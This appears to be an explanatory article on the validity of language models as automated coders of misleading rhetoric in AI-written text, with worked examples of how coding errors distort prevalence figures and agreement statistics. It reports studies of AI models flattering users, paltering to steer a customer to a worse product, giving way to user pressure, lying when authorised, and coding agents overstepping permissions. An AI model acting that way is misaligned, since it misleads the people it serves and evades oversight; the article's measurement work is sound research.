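# Validity of language models as automated coders of misleading rhetoric

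## What a language model does when it codes misleading rhetoric

In the social sciences, coding means assigning texts to categories according to written rules, which turns a reader's impressions into data that others can count and check. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models for this work, and they now use them to code text that other language models wrote. They look in particular for tactics, which are ways of presenting a claim that can mislead, such as flattery, vague qualifiers or the selective omission of facts. The writer model produces the text, and the model coder labels it using a codebook of definitions, rules and examples that determine when a label applies. The usual result is a tactic's prevalence, which is the share of texts in a defined set that contain it.

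A small case shows what the work consists of. Someone asks a chatbot whether sinks drain in opposite directions north and south of the equator. They do not, as a rule, but the chatbot replies:

> You're sharp to ask! Yes, sinks drain clockwise in Australia and counterclockwise in Canada. Plumbers confirm it. The Coriolis effect turns moving water in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

The answer is invented, but the question comes from a set used in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) to study how far people rely on an AI adviser. The paper's codebook can be used to label the answer by hand for three tactics: flattery, appeal to authority and misleading omission. Flattery is present because the opening words compliment the reader's intelligence. Appeal to authority is less clear, because plumbers may or may not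 count as experts, but the codebook gives "pilots confirm" as an example, and plumbers are close enough to pilots for the label to apply. Misleading omission is harder to label because the coder has to know some physics. The last sentence is true, since the Earth's rotation does deflect large bodies of moving water in this way. But none of the four sentences mentions that the effect is far too weak to govern a sink, so a coder who didn't know the physics would mark the omission as absent.

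Long before language models existed, political scientists coded text by machine, counting words from dictionaries or training classifiers on hand-coded examples. They attributed any disagreement with a human coder to the algorithm, according to Nakamura, Tan and Yean's *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026). In 2023 Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT matched reference labels more often than paid crowd workers did, while Pangakis and colleagues argued that every new task needs its own validation. Meanwhile, computer scientists were using language models to grade other models' answers, a practice that Gu, Jiang and colleagues reviewed in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024). Using a language model to code an AI's rhetoric draws on both text coding and model grading.

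### From a pile of texts to a percentage

The first step is choosing the texts, which determines what the final percentage describes. For *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) wrote scenes in which a user insists on a falsehood, begs for a document the model should refuse to write, or wants approval for a bad plan, and sent them to 60 models. For a second set, Parikh kept only scenes to which a trial panel of eleven models responded differently, since a scene that every model handles alike doesn't help compare them. The models gave way in 22 percent of conversations in the first set and 34 percent in the second. Neither number estimates how often chatbots give way in ordinary use. Parikh accepts that loss of realism in order to compare companies fairly.

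Jones and colleagues built their codebook from 50 candidate strategies that they had found by reading transcripts. Two raters tried all 50 on a validation set. The team then dropped the strategies that the raters never marked or could not apply consistently, and merged the remaining 25 into 14 categories. Merging affects what the reported figures mean. The category of misleading statements combines five strategies, one of which is urging the reader to choose the wrong option without giving an argument. A bare "You should pick B!" can therefore put a conversation among the 37 percent of AI conversations that contain a misleading statement, though many readers of that figure will imagine something more cunning. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models respond to factual errors, by contrast codes praise and confirmation separately, because earlier work suggests that flattery and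 agreement are different behaviours.

The researcher then joins codebook and text into a prompt. Gu and colleagues write the operation as

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow P_{\text{LLM}}(x \oplus C)$$

where $x$ is the text to be judged, $C$ is the context (here the codebook and instructions), $\oplus$ joins the two, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the evaluation that the model generates from its probability distribution $P_{\text{LLM}}$. The formula contains no step at which the model looks up a rule and checks it. As Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren point out in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), a language model returns a likely continuation, which need not be the correct label. Small instructions also set thresholds. Jones and colleagues instructed their model coder, GPT-5.5, to tag only strategies that were clearly present and significant,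 and under that instruction the passing compliment in the sink answer might go unlabelled.

The model can return a score, a yes or no, a choice from a list or a preference between two texts. For tactics, it mostly returns a yes or no for a whole conversation, an answer, a sentence or a phrase. The choice of unit can greatly change the measured prevalence. If one sentence in every ten-sentence answer flatters the reader, the prevalence of flattery is 10 percent by sentence and 100 percent by answer. Jones and colleagues labelled whole conversations, whereas in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) GPT-4o labelled single sentences, so the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable. Some researchers also ask for the span, the exact words that justify the label. The human raters in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*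 (2026) marked spans and could give each phrase only one tactic. Under that rule, "Plumbers confirm it" could be labelled an appeal to authority or an invented fact, but not both. Jones and colleagues allow both labels, and their prompt illustrates each with a line about pilots confirming something.

When several model coders label the same text, researchers need a rule for combining their labels. Parikh ran six coders, required each to supply a verbatim quotation for every label, and counted a label when at least three coders applied it. With the same votes, the figures could only fall or stay the same as the required number of coders rose from one to six. Jones and colleagues used a single model coder for their final figures, but they also combined labels, marking a category as present if the coder found at least one strategy in it.

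The last step, counting, is the only mechanical one, but the overall rate it produces depends on how the researchers set up the conversations. Jones and colleagues found false statements in 51 percent of the AI conversations they coded. They had assigned the writer models a false position in about half of the conversations, and false statements appeared in 94 percent of those and 7 percent of the rest. If they had assigned a false position in only a quarter of the conversations, the same two rates would have given an overall figure of about 29 percent.

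### Why some tactics are harder to code than others

Flattery and appeals to authority are wording-based tactics, so a coder can identify them with little more than the text and a definition. Sometimes the task doesn't even require a language model. Parikh searched the transcripts for a few fixed strings, and the resulting rates correlated at 0.71 with the coded rate of expressed empathy and at 0.75 with the coded rate at which models cited themselves.

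Some tactics can't be identified from wording alone, even though they seem to be defined by it. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of four misleading tactics in assistants' answers, defines weasel words as vague qualifiers that dodge a firm statement, and lists "some", "many" and "might" among the signs. These qualifiers are easy to find, but whether they dodge anything depends on the evidence. For example, "may help in some cases" is evasive if a product plainly works or plainly fails, but accurate if the results are mixed.

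Coding false claims is fact-based, because the coder needs knowledge that the text does not supply. In one group of conversations, the writer model argued correctly that the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball, but it put Mount Everest at about 0.15 mm on that scale. The right figure is about 0.04 mm, and a coder must do the division to catch the error. The instructions that Jones and colleagues print contain no answer key, so the model coder apparently had to rely on what it had learned in training. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes a safer arrangement, in which the writer models argue over a case with a fixed body of evidence and the coder receives all of that evidence as a numbered list. A claim then counts as false if it states a specific, checkable fact, such as a named person, a document or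 a date, that matches no item on the list. This makes the label easy to audit, but the definition is narrow and excludes unwarranted conclusions drawn from real evidence.

Omissions are also fact-based, and one of the best safeguards in the pipeline, quoting the rhetoric being coded, does not work for them. A model coder can quote a compliment, but when a warning is missing, it can quote only the sentence next to where the warning should have been.

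Paltering means saying true things while leaving out what matters, in order to create a false impression. It therefore depends on intent, which a coder cannot determine from the text alone. One example from Liang and colleagues is the sentence "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns." Suppose an AI financial adviser writes this to a customer, and it is true. If the adviser's instructions describe a fund with good returns and modest risk, the sentence is honest. If they describe a high-risk fund with opaque strategies, and the adviser leaves that out, the same sentence is paltering. If they contain nothing about risk, the adviser has concealed nothing, although the customer may be just as badly misled.

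Liang and colleagues could tell such cases apart because they controlled what information the writer model was given. In one scenario, a customer needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine particles, and asks for the cheapest that has one. The model's private product list shows a $302 cleaner with the filter and a $268 cleaner whose filter type is unspecified. After training on human feedback, the model recommends the $268 cleaner as the cheapest that "may" meet the requirement, and praises its cord and bagless design. A coder who has the product list can easily label this answer, but without the list it reads as ordinary sales talk. Yet the people the researchers recruited to label a related set of scenarios saw only the user's question and the assistant's answer, so they had to guess at anything the assistant held back.

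Even with access to the prompt, a coder cannot always tell whether a model's false statement is deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model can state a falsehood because it is mistaken, so a label of deception requires evidence that the model believed one thing and asserted another. Experimenters sometimes avoid this problem by setting the intent themselves: Jones and colleagues instructed their writer models to win the participant over and authorised them to lie. A researcher with a log of ordinary chats has no such instructions to consult. Another option is to measure effects. Liang and colleagues recorded what their customers went on to buy, and found that after feedback training, paltering was associated with a larger loss to the customer than any of the other three tactics. This provides evidence of harm, which a label alone does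 not, but it requires people who act on the text. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which took its eight manipulative cues from workshops with academic experts, attributes the general difficulty to cues that are partly open to interpretation and have no precise linguistic markers.

### A coder can be consistent and wrong

A model coder is reliable to the extent that repeated runs, or different coders, give the same labels. It is valid here to the extent that it applies a label to all and only the texts that really are instances of the tactic, across the whole set behind the published percentage. Validity therefore also depends on the codebook. If the codebook's definition of a misleading statement covers things that few people would call misleading, a model that follows it perfectly will still produce a misleading figure.

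A coding method can be reliable without being valid. A program that labels every answer containing "may" as weasel wording will return the same results every time, but it will mislabel careful scientists who use the word to express real uncertainty. Nakamura and colleagues describe a real tension here, because keyword rules are trivial to replicate but usually lose the concept, while a more holistic reading keeps the concept but leaves more to the reader's judgment.

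Language models can behave like the ten-line program in less obvious ways. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) examined 348 submissions to the European Commission's consultation on AI regulation whose senders had also answered a survey. A language model scored each submission five times for concern about safety, concern about rights and the importance of explainability. The five runs agreed almost perfectly, with intraclass correlations above 0.99, but the scores correlated with the senders' survey answers at between 0.03 and 0.18. The model may not have misread anything, because the prompt captured how prominently a text voiced a concern, while the survey measured how strongly the sender felt it, and a trade association writing to a regulator has reasons to let the two differ. But the scores would have been a very poor measure of what the senders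 believed, and repeating the runs would not have revealed this.

Agreement between different coders is better evidence than agreement between runs, but it doesn't show that the codes are correct either. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. Their judgments correlated modestly with each other, at 0.21 to 0.35, but at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both mistook negative wording for rejection. This is a single study, and it tested prediction rather than coding, but a shared false cue could also lead coders to agree on wrong labels for rhetoric.

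Pita proposes breaking a concept into components, requiring separate textual evidence for each, and combining them by a stated rule. For paltering, the components might be that the statement is true, that the writer model had another relevant fact, that it left that fact out, and that a reader would draw a false conclusion as a result. A coder that returned four answers instead of one would at least show where a label came from. But evidence that the writer model had the other fact lies outside the text, so the method would have to allow sources such as the product list.

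### What human labels are

Researchers test validity by comparing the model's codes with reference labels, which nearly always come from people. They then use statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would give, to measure how closely the model matches those labels, regardless of the labels' quality.

When a model and a human coder disagree, Nakamura and colleagues distinguish three possibilities: the model is wrong, the person is wrong, or the text and the rule allow more than one defensible reading. All three could apply to the three-word sentence about plumbers. If the model marks an appeal to authority and the human does not, the model may be treating too many people as experts, the human may have skimmed the sentence, or the codebook may never have settled who counts as an expert. Rewriting the rule is one way to find out. When Nakamura and colleagues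 clarified an underspecified codebook, agreement rose both among people and between people and models, which suggests that the unclear rule had caused some of the disagreement.

Reference labels also depend on choices about how to produce them. Liang and colleagues used the majority view of ten participants and resolved ties in favour of the tactic, so an answer that split participants five to five was labelled as paltering. Parikh compared three people's labels with those of the model coders and accepted 113 additional marks, 112 of which at least three model coders had already proposed. Parikh acknowledges that the later agreement between this reference and the model coders is partly circular.

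Human labels are still necessary, because a model cannot validate its own coding and someone has to decide what the tactic is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) accordingly treats the model as a synthetic coder, subject to the same checks as a human one. Fang and colleagues warn that even carefully made reference labels contain errors, but they still want researchers to have a set that they keep out of the prompt and any training data. They also want researchers to decide before coding how much agreement will be enough, based on how they intend to use the labels.

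## How coding errors move a prevalence figure

How much agreement is enough depends on how common the tactic is. A model coder that labels 90 percent of texts correctly can give the exact prevalence of a tactic that appears in half of them, but with the same accuracy it can report nearly three times the true figure for a tactic that appears in one text in twenty. Epidemiologists have long known this problem from screening tests for rare diseases, and researchers who study model coders have borrowed several of their formulas.

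### From four cells to one equation

Suppose a writer model produces 1,000 answers, of which 50 flatter the reader, and a model coder labels each answer as flattering or not. Assume for the moment that the reference labels are correct. Each answer then falls into one of four cells, depending on its reference label and the coder's label.

| | Flattery present | Flattery absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
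| Labelled as flattery | 45 true positives (TP) | 95 false positives (FP) | 140 |
| Not labelled | 5 false negatives (FN) | 855 true negatives (TN) | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity (Se) is the share of flattering answers that the coder labels as flattery. Specificity (Sp) is the share of non-flattering answers that it does not label as flattery. Precision is the share of its flattery labels that are correct.

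$$\text{Se} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{45}{50} = 0.90 \qquad \text{Sp} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP} = \frac{855}{950} = 0.90 \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{45}{140} \approx 0.32$$

If 50 of 1,000 answers contain flattery and the coder mislabels a tenth of each group, it misses five flattering answers and wrongly labels 95 of the other 950 as flattery. It is right about 900 answers but labels 140 as flattery, so the researcher would publish a prevalence of 14 percent when the true figure is 5 percent. The five misses change the estimate little compared with the 95 false positives, which are almost twice the number of real cases.

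The same reasoning works for any error rates. Let $p$ be the true prevalence and $q$ the share of texts that the coder labels. The coder labels a fraction Se of the texts that contain the tactic and a fraction 1 − Sp of those that lack it, so on average

$$q = \text{Se}\cdot p + (1-\text{Sp})(1-p)$$

which here gives 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.14. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same equation for language models that mark other models' answers as correct or incorrect.

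Coding more texts does not correct the figure, because sample size does not appear in the equation. With 1,000 answers, the usual 95 percent confidence interval around 14 percent runs from about 12 to 16. With 100,000 it runs from 13.8 to 14.2, so the wrong figure looks more certain. With this coder, the equation also gives a minimum figure of about 10 percent, even for a writer model that never flattered anyone. A researcher who knows Se and Sp can solve the equation for $p$, which is the basis of one family of corrections.

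### When the errors cancel

If 500 of the 1,000 answers contain flattery, the same coder correctly labels 450 of them, misses 50, and wrongly labels 50 of the rest. The total is 500, so the figure is exactly right although 100 labels are wrong. Subtracting $p$ from both sides of the equation shows why:

$$q - p = (1-\text{Sp})(1-p) - (1-\text{Se})\,p$$

The first term is the share of all texts that are false positives, and the second is the share that are false negatives. The figure is unbiased when these two are equal, however large they are. For a coder with fixed error rates, that happens at only one prevalence:

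$$p^{*} = \frac{1-\text{Sp}}{(1-\text{Sp})+(1-\text{Se})}$$

Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that accepts 30 percent of incorrect answers and rejects 10 percent of correct ones. These errors cancel out when the true accuracy is 75 percent, so the model overstates any accuracy below that and understates any accuracy above it. For a coder with equal error rates, the errors cancel out at a prevalence of 50 percent, so it overstates the prevalence of any rarer tactic. A coder with a sensitivity of 90 percent would need a specificity of about 99.5 percent to measure a prevalence of 5 percent correctly.

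The rarer a tactic is, the more its measured prevalence depends on the false positive rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that estimates each day what share of views went to content that breaks a given rule. If the true share is 0.1 percent, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent makes about half of all flagged items wrong and nearly doubles the figure. The engineers therefore write their prompts primarily to limit false positives, subject to a minimum sensitivity, and they treat any sudden rise as suspect until they have rechecked the items behind it. They also note that experts who review the false positives usually find material close to breaking the rule. False positives in coding rhetoric may also be near misses. If a coder labels every "good question"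 as flattery, the inflated figure measures general politeness rather than the tactic in the codebook.

Rules for combining labels also change the false positive rate. If each of the five strategies that Jones and colleagues merged into the category of misleading statements had a false positive rate of 2 percent, and the errors were independent, the merged category would have a rate of nearly 10 percent. Parikh's rule, which requires three votes out of six, lowers the rate. Under this rule, six independent coders who each mislabelled 10 percent of clean texts would together mislabel less than 2 percent of them, although the reduction is smaller when coders make the same mistakes. Requiring more votes also lowers sensitivity, because it discards some real cases.

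Sometimes the errors cancel by luck. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open models label 500 tweets for hate speech, 43.0 percent of which were hateful according to the reference labels. One of the models, Zephyr, also labeled 43.0 percent of the tweets hateful, but it missed 68 hateful tweets (31.6 percent of them) and wrongly flagged 68 of the others (23.9 percent). At those rates, the errors cancel only when about 43 percent of the tweets are hateful. If the same rates held in a set where 5 percent were hateful, Zephyr would label 26 percent hateful.

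A researcher who chooses prompts by how closely their totals match the true prevalence can pick the worse prompt. When Kotte let Zephyr reason briefly before answering, its miss rate fell to 20.2 percent, and the published numbers imply that its false alarms also fell slightly. But the prevalence figure rose to 47.0 percent, further from the true value, because misses fell more than false alarms.

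### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Raw agreement is a poor guide to a rare tactic. In the example with 50 flattering answers, a program that never applied the label would agree with the reference labels 95 percent of the time and so beat the model coder, which manages 90. Cohen's kappa deals with this by subtracting the agreement that two coders would reach by chance if each kept to its own overall rate of labelling:

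$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_o = \frac{TP+TN}{N}, \qquad P_e = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

Here $N$ is the number of texts, $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. With $p$ = 0.05 and $q$ = 0.14, chance agreement is 0.824, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.824) / (1 − 0.824), or about 0.43, compared with zero for the program that never applies the label.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

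$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

In this formula, $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between pairs of labels on the same text, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled among the texts. In the example, the reference and the model together supply 2,000 labels, 190 of them positive, which gives a $D_e$ of about 0.172 and an alpha of about 0.42. The choice of statistic therefore makes little difference with two coders and a yes-or-no label. Alpha is more useful in larger designs because, as *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* explains, it works with any number of coders and with missing labels, as long as each text has at least two labels.

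Both statistics depend on prevalence as well as on the coder. The table below holds sensitivity and specificity at 0.90, so raw agreement is 90 percent in every row.

| True prevalence | Prevalence from the coder | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% | 8% | 0.14 |
| 5% | 14% | 32% | 0.43 |
| 20% | 26% | 69% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 82% | 99% | 0.59 |

Kappa can also be low when two people agree on most cases, if nearly all their agreements fall in one category. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who marked 60 eyes as "breeding yes" or "breeding no" and agreed on 53 of them. Kappa was only 0.18, because 52 of the 53 agreements were on "yes". When the paper split the 53 agreements evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa rose to 0.77.

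Researchers disagree about how to interpret a low kappa on a rare category. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their permissions, compared human labels with those of Gemini-3-Flash and found a kappa of 0.85 for one kind of violation but −0.01 and −0.02 for two rare kinds. It attributes the negative values largely to the rarity of the violations, because a few disagreements can then lower kappa sharply even when raw agreement is high. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) likewise warns that skewed labels can lower both kappa and alpha, and it reports raw agreement alongside them.

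This is correct, but it doesn't show that the labels are accurate. Kappa is negative only when TP × TN is smaller than FP × FN, and for a rare category that means the coder and the people agreed on almost none of the positives. There may have been too few violations to judge the coder fairly, in which case more need to be found. Until then, high raw agreement that something rare is absent is not evidence that the coder can recognise it. The kappa of 0.43 in the flattery example also reflects a real problem, since two thirds of the positive labels behind the 14 percent figure are wrong.

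Kappa is less useful for ranking coders across tactics, because a coder with the same skill gets 0.14 on one tactic and 0.80 on another. It also doesn't show the direction of the bias. If people had found flattery in 140 answers and the model in 50, with the same 45 in common, kappa would still be 0.43. To tell an overcount from an undercount, a reader needs either the four cells or the sensitivity, specificity and prevalence to rebuild them.

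### Three hundred sentences about a conspiracy theory

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* is unusual in reporting every cell of its comparison between human and model labels. GPT-4o labeled the persuasion strategies in sentences that an AI had written to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Most of these strategies are not misleading, but coding errors affect their measured prevalence in the same way. To check the labels, the researchers had 9 to 11 people code each of 300 randomly chosen sentences and used the majority view as the reference. Both the people and GPT-4o could select one or more of seven strategies, or "none of these", for each sentence. The paper gives the cells as percentages, which convert to the following numbers of sentences.

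| Label | Both | Model only | People only | Neither | People's figure | Model's figure | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | 65 | 18 | 35 | 182 | 33.3% | 27.7% | 0.58 |
| Stories and metaphors | 1 | 4 | 2 | 293 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0.24 |
| Building rapport | 40 | 9 | 21 | 230 | 20.3% | 16.3% | 0.67 |
| Emphasizing unknowns | 33 | 33 | 4 | 230 | 12.3% | 22.0% | 0.57 |
| Highlighting harms | 10 | 10 | 11 | 269 | 7.0% | 6.7% | 0.45 |
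| Socratic questioning | 19 | 7 | 2 | 272 | 7.0% | 8.7% | 0.79 |
| Credible sources | 30 | 6 | 22 | 242 | 17.3% | 12.0% | 0.63 |
| None of these | 1 | 14 | 0 | 285 | 0.3% | 5.0% | 0.12 |
| All labels pooled | 199 | 101 | 97 | 2,003 | 12.3% | 12.5% | 0.62 |

For stories and metaphors, GPT-4o and the human coders agree on 294 of 300 sentences, or 98 percent. A program that never applied the label would have reached 99 percent. Kappa is 0.24 because the model and the coders agree on only one positive sentence. The reference set contains only three positives, too few to show much about how well GPT-4o recognises a metaphor.

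GPT-4o overestimated the prevalence of emphasizing unknowns, although it found 33 of the 37 sentences in which people saw the strategy, a sensitivity of 89 percent, and had a specificity of 87 percent. At a prevalence of 12.3 percent, those rates produce a figure of 22 percent, and half of the sentences counted in it are ones that people did not label. For highlighting harms, the model labeled 20 sentences and people labeled 21, but only 10 were the same. The model's total is therefore a good estimate of overall prevalence, but a researcher who used its 20 sentences to study how an AI talks about harm would include 10 that people did not label.

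The pooled row's two prevalence figures differ by less than 0.2 percentage points only because the row adds different strategies together, which lets overcounts and undercounts offset one another. The model overcounted unknowns by 29 sentences and "none of these" by 14, while it undercounted rational persuasion by 17, credible sources by 16 and rapport by 12. The row looks the best of all, and the paper describes its kappa of 0.62 as good, but the excess of unknowns doesn't correct the undercount for a reader who wants to know how often an AI appeals to credible sources.

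The numbers may also overstate the model's performance. The table describes its labels as coming from a "Sixth Round", but the paper does not explain what happened in the earlier rounds or whether the researchers revised the prompt against these same 300 sentences. If they did, the model's agreement on the remaining sentences is probably lower. Fang and colleagues explain that even equally good prompts will score differently by chance on a small labelled set, so picking the highest score favours a prompt that did well by luck. They recommend using separate parts of the labelled data to develop prompts, choose among them and measure final performance.

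Some of the apparent errors could also be the human coders' mistakes. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) calculates how imperfect reference labels distort the evaluation of a diagnostic model. If 10 percent of patients have a disease, and the reference labels catch every case but wrongly mark 10 percent of healthy patients, a perfect diagnostic model will appear to have a sensitivity of only about 53 percent. In the conspiracy study, GPT-4o's sensitivity for credible sources was 58 percent, and the table alone doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from human coders applying the label too freely.

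### Comparing two groups

Many studies use prevalence figures to compare groups, such as two writer models or one model before and after training. If the coder has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, subtracting one group's equation from the other's removes the constant 1 − Sp and leaves

$$q_A - q_B = (\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1)(p_A - p_B)$$

The factor Se + Sp − 1 is Youden's J, a measure from diagnostic testing that equals 1 for a perfect coder and 0 for one that guesses. Suppose model A flatters readers in 15 percent of its answers and model B in 5 percent. If Se and Sp are both 0.90, J is 0.80, and the measured rates are 22 and 14 percent. The difference shrinks from 10 points to 8, but A still has the higher rate. The ratio of A's rate to B's shrinks more, from three to about one and a half.

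The best coder for a comparison may therefore differ from the best coder for a single figure. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two coders tested on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. The first caught 63 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 other responses, and the second caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. Their prevalence figures would be 19.6 and 11.6 percent, so the second is nearer to the true 8.3 percent. Collot and colleagues prefer the first because they want to compare models and it has the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49. But its extra false positives also add noise, so at this prevalence the two coders would need about the same number of texts to detect a small difference.

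All this assumes equal error rates. When the rates differ between the groups, which is differential error, the equation gains two terms:

$$q_A - q_B = J_B\,(p_A - p_B) + (\text{Se}_A - \text{Se}_B)\,p_A - (\text{Sp}_A - \text{Sp}_B)(1 - p_A)$$

If two models have the same true prevalence, any measured difference between them comes from the coder. Suppose both models flatter readers in 5 percent of answers and the coder's sensitivity is 0.90 for both, but its specificity is 0.90 for A and 0.95 for B, perhaps because A's warm tone sets off more false positives. The measured figures are then 14 and 9.25 percent, a gap of almost five points. Differences in sensitivity matter much less for a rare tactic. If sensitivity were 0.90 for A and 0.70 for B, with equal specificity, the gap would be only one point. Error rates could differ between models if, for example, the coder is lenient toward text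 from its own model family.

High accuracy offers little protection against distorted estimates. In a simulation in *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), an annotator who made random errors reduced a true effect of 1.0 to about 0.62. Two annotators with systematic errors distorted the effect more, even though they were more accurate overall. Using different coders for different groups can easily introduce systematic errors. Kotte found that Zephyr labeled 43.0 percent of 500 tweets as hate speech, while Mistral, another small model, labeled 75.2 percent of the same tweets as hate speech. A researcher who switched from Zephyr to Mistral halfway through a study could mistake the 32-point difference for a change in the tweets.

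Coding errors can reverse a comparison between two groups even when the same coder codes both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two language models grade exam answers by two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. In biology, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind with one grader and 11.5 with the other. Both graders were far worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma 3 had written them, with J at 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5. In mathematics, where the models were practically tied, the raw grades put Gemma 3 about four points behind, and the confidence intervals excluded zero. Grading exam answers is a different task from coding rhetoric, but the same equation applies to both.

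In the conspiracy study, GPT-4o's labels suggest that the AI emphasized unknowns 7.2 percentage points more often when it discussed the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life than in earlier dialogues about classic conspiracy theories. If the error rates in the table applied to both sets, the real difference would be about 9.4 points. But the human coders were told that every conversation was about the attempt on Trump, so their labels give no error rates for the older dialogues. The false positive rate for unknowns in the 300 sentences was about 12.5 percent. If it was only about 4 percent in the older dialogues, with the same sensitivity, coding errors could account for the whole difference. This is conceivable, because sentences about a recent event often mention open questions while mainly making another point. The paper's own example of rational persuasion contains the words "while his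 motives remain unclear", which a model coder could easily label as emphasizing unknowns too. The researchers' explanation, that the AI urged caution because little was known, is at least as plausible. Human labels for a sample of the older dialogues would help to decide between the two explanations.

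## Agreement with human coders, tactic by tactic

In the conspiracy dialogues, GPT-4o's labels matched people's well for Socratic questioning and poorly for metaphors. Agreement is just as uneven in other comparisons of model and human coders. Jones and colleagues give the fullest breakdown for tactics that can mislead. They used GPT-5.5 to label 3,563 conversations in which an adviser, usually an AI, argued for one of two answers to a question about physics, probability, logic or general knowledge. Every question had a known correct answer. To check the labels, two of the researchers separately coded a validation set, and 140 of its conversations remained in the final comparison.

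### False statements and misleading ones

For each category, the paper gives Cohen's kappa between the two people, and a Krippendorff's alpha that pools both people and GPT-5.5. Alpha does not isolate the model, because one of its three pairs of coders consists of the two people. When every coder labels every text, however, alpha is close to the average agreement over the three pairs, so removing the human pair leaves a rough estimate for the model:

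$$\kappa_{\text{model, people}} \approx \frac{3\alpha - \kappa_{\text{people}}}{2}$$

The table gives the published figures for the advisers' tactics, along with this estimate.

| Category | Kappa, two people | Alpha, people and model | Model with people (estimate) | Share of AI conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 50.9% |
| Mathematics | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 45.1% |
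| Acknowledging the other view | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 57.2% |
| Personal questions | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 9.5% |
| Analogy | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 12.4% |
| Appeal to a principle | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 31.0% |
| Appeal to authority | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 6.5% |
| Flattery | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 32.7% |
| Conceding | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 4.0% |
| Misleading statements | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 36.6% |

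With 140 conversations, the kappas in the middle of the table are uncertain by 0.15 or more in either direction, so the ranking of analogy, authority and flattery is unreliable. The gap between the kappas for false and misleading statements is too wide to be sampling error. If misleading statements were as common in the validation set as in the whole collection, the two researchers disagreed about them in roughly 30 percent of the conversations.

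People and the model agree best on false statements, even though spotting one takes factual knowledge. One reason is that the codebook counts restating the wrong answer as a false statement, so the side the adviser takes nearly determines the label. GPT-5.5 marks a false statement in 94 percent of conversations where the adviser defends a wrong answer and 7 percent where the adviser defends a right one. If the two kinds of conversation were equally common, a coder who checked only the adviser's side would agree with GPT-5.5 at a kappa of about 0.87. The kappa of 0.76 between people and the model is therefore good evidence that both can tell which answer is wrong, but much weaker evidence that they can catch a single false detail in an otherwise correct argument, such as the wrong height for a scaled-down Mount Everest.

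To code a statement as misleading, the coder has to know the right answer and also decide whether a true remark, a missing caveat or a misapplied principle would push the reader toward the wrong conclusion. Almost anything said in support of a wrong answer might do so. Jones and colleagues interpret this category cautiously and suggest that misleading behaviour may be hard to monitor for the same reason. They report that advisers made misleading statements without also making false ones in only 51 of the 3,563 conversations. This would reassure anyone who worries that an AI might mislead people with true statements instead of lying. But the finding relies on the label with the weakest agreement and on a definition of falsehood so broad that recommending the wrong answer usually meets it.

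The figures for rare tactics rest on very few cases. Jones and colleagues report that the raters agreed on 95 percent of conversations for appeals to authority and 96 percent for concessions. Together with the kappas, these percentages imply that both raters marked the same five appeals to authority, while seven more were marked by only one rater. For concessions, they agreed on three and disagreed on six. GPT-5.5 seems to match the raters better on appeals to authority than they match each other, but a few different decisions would reverse that.

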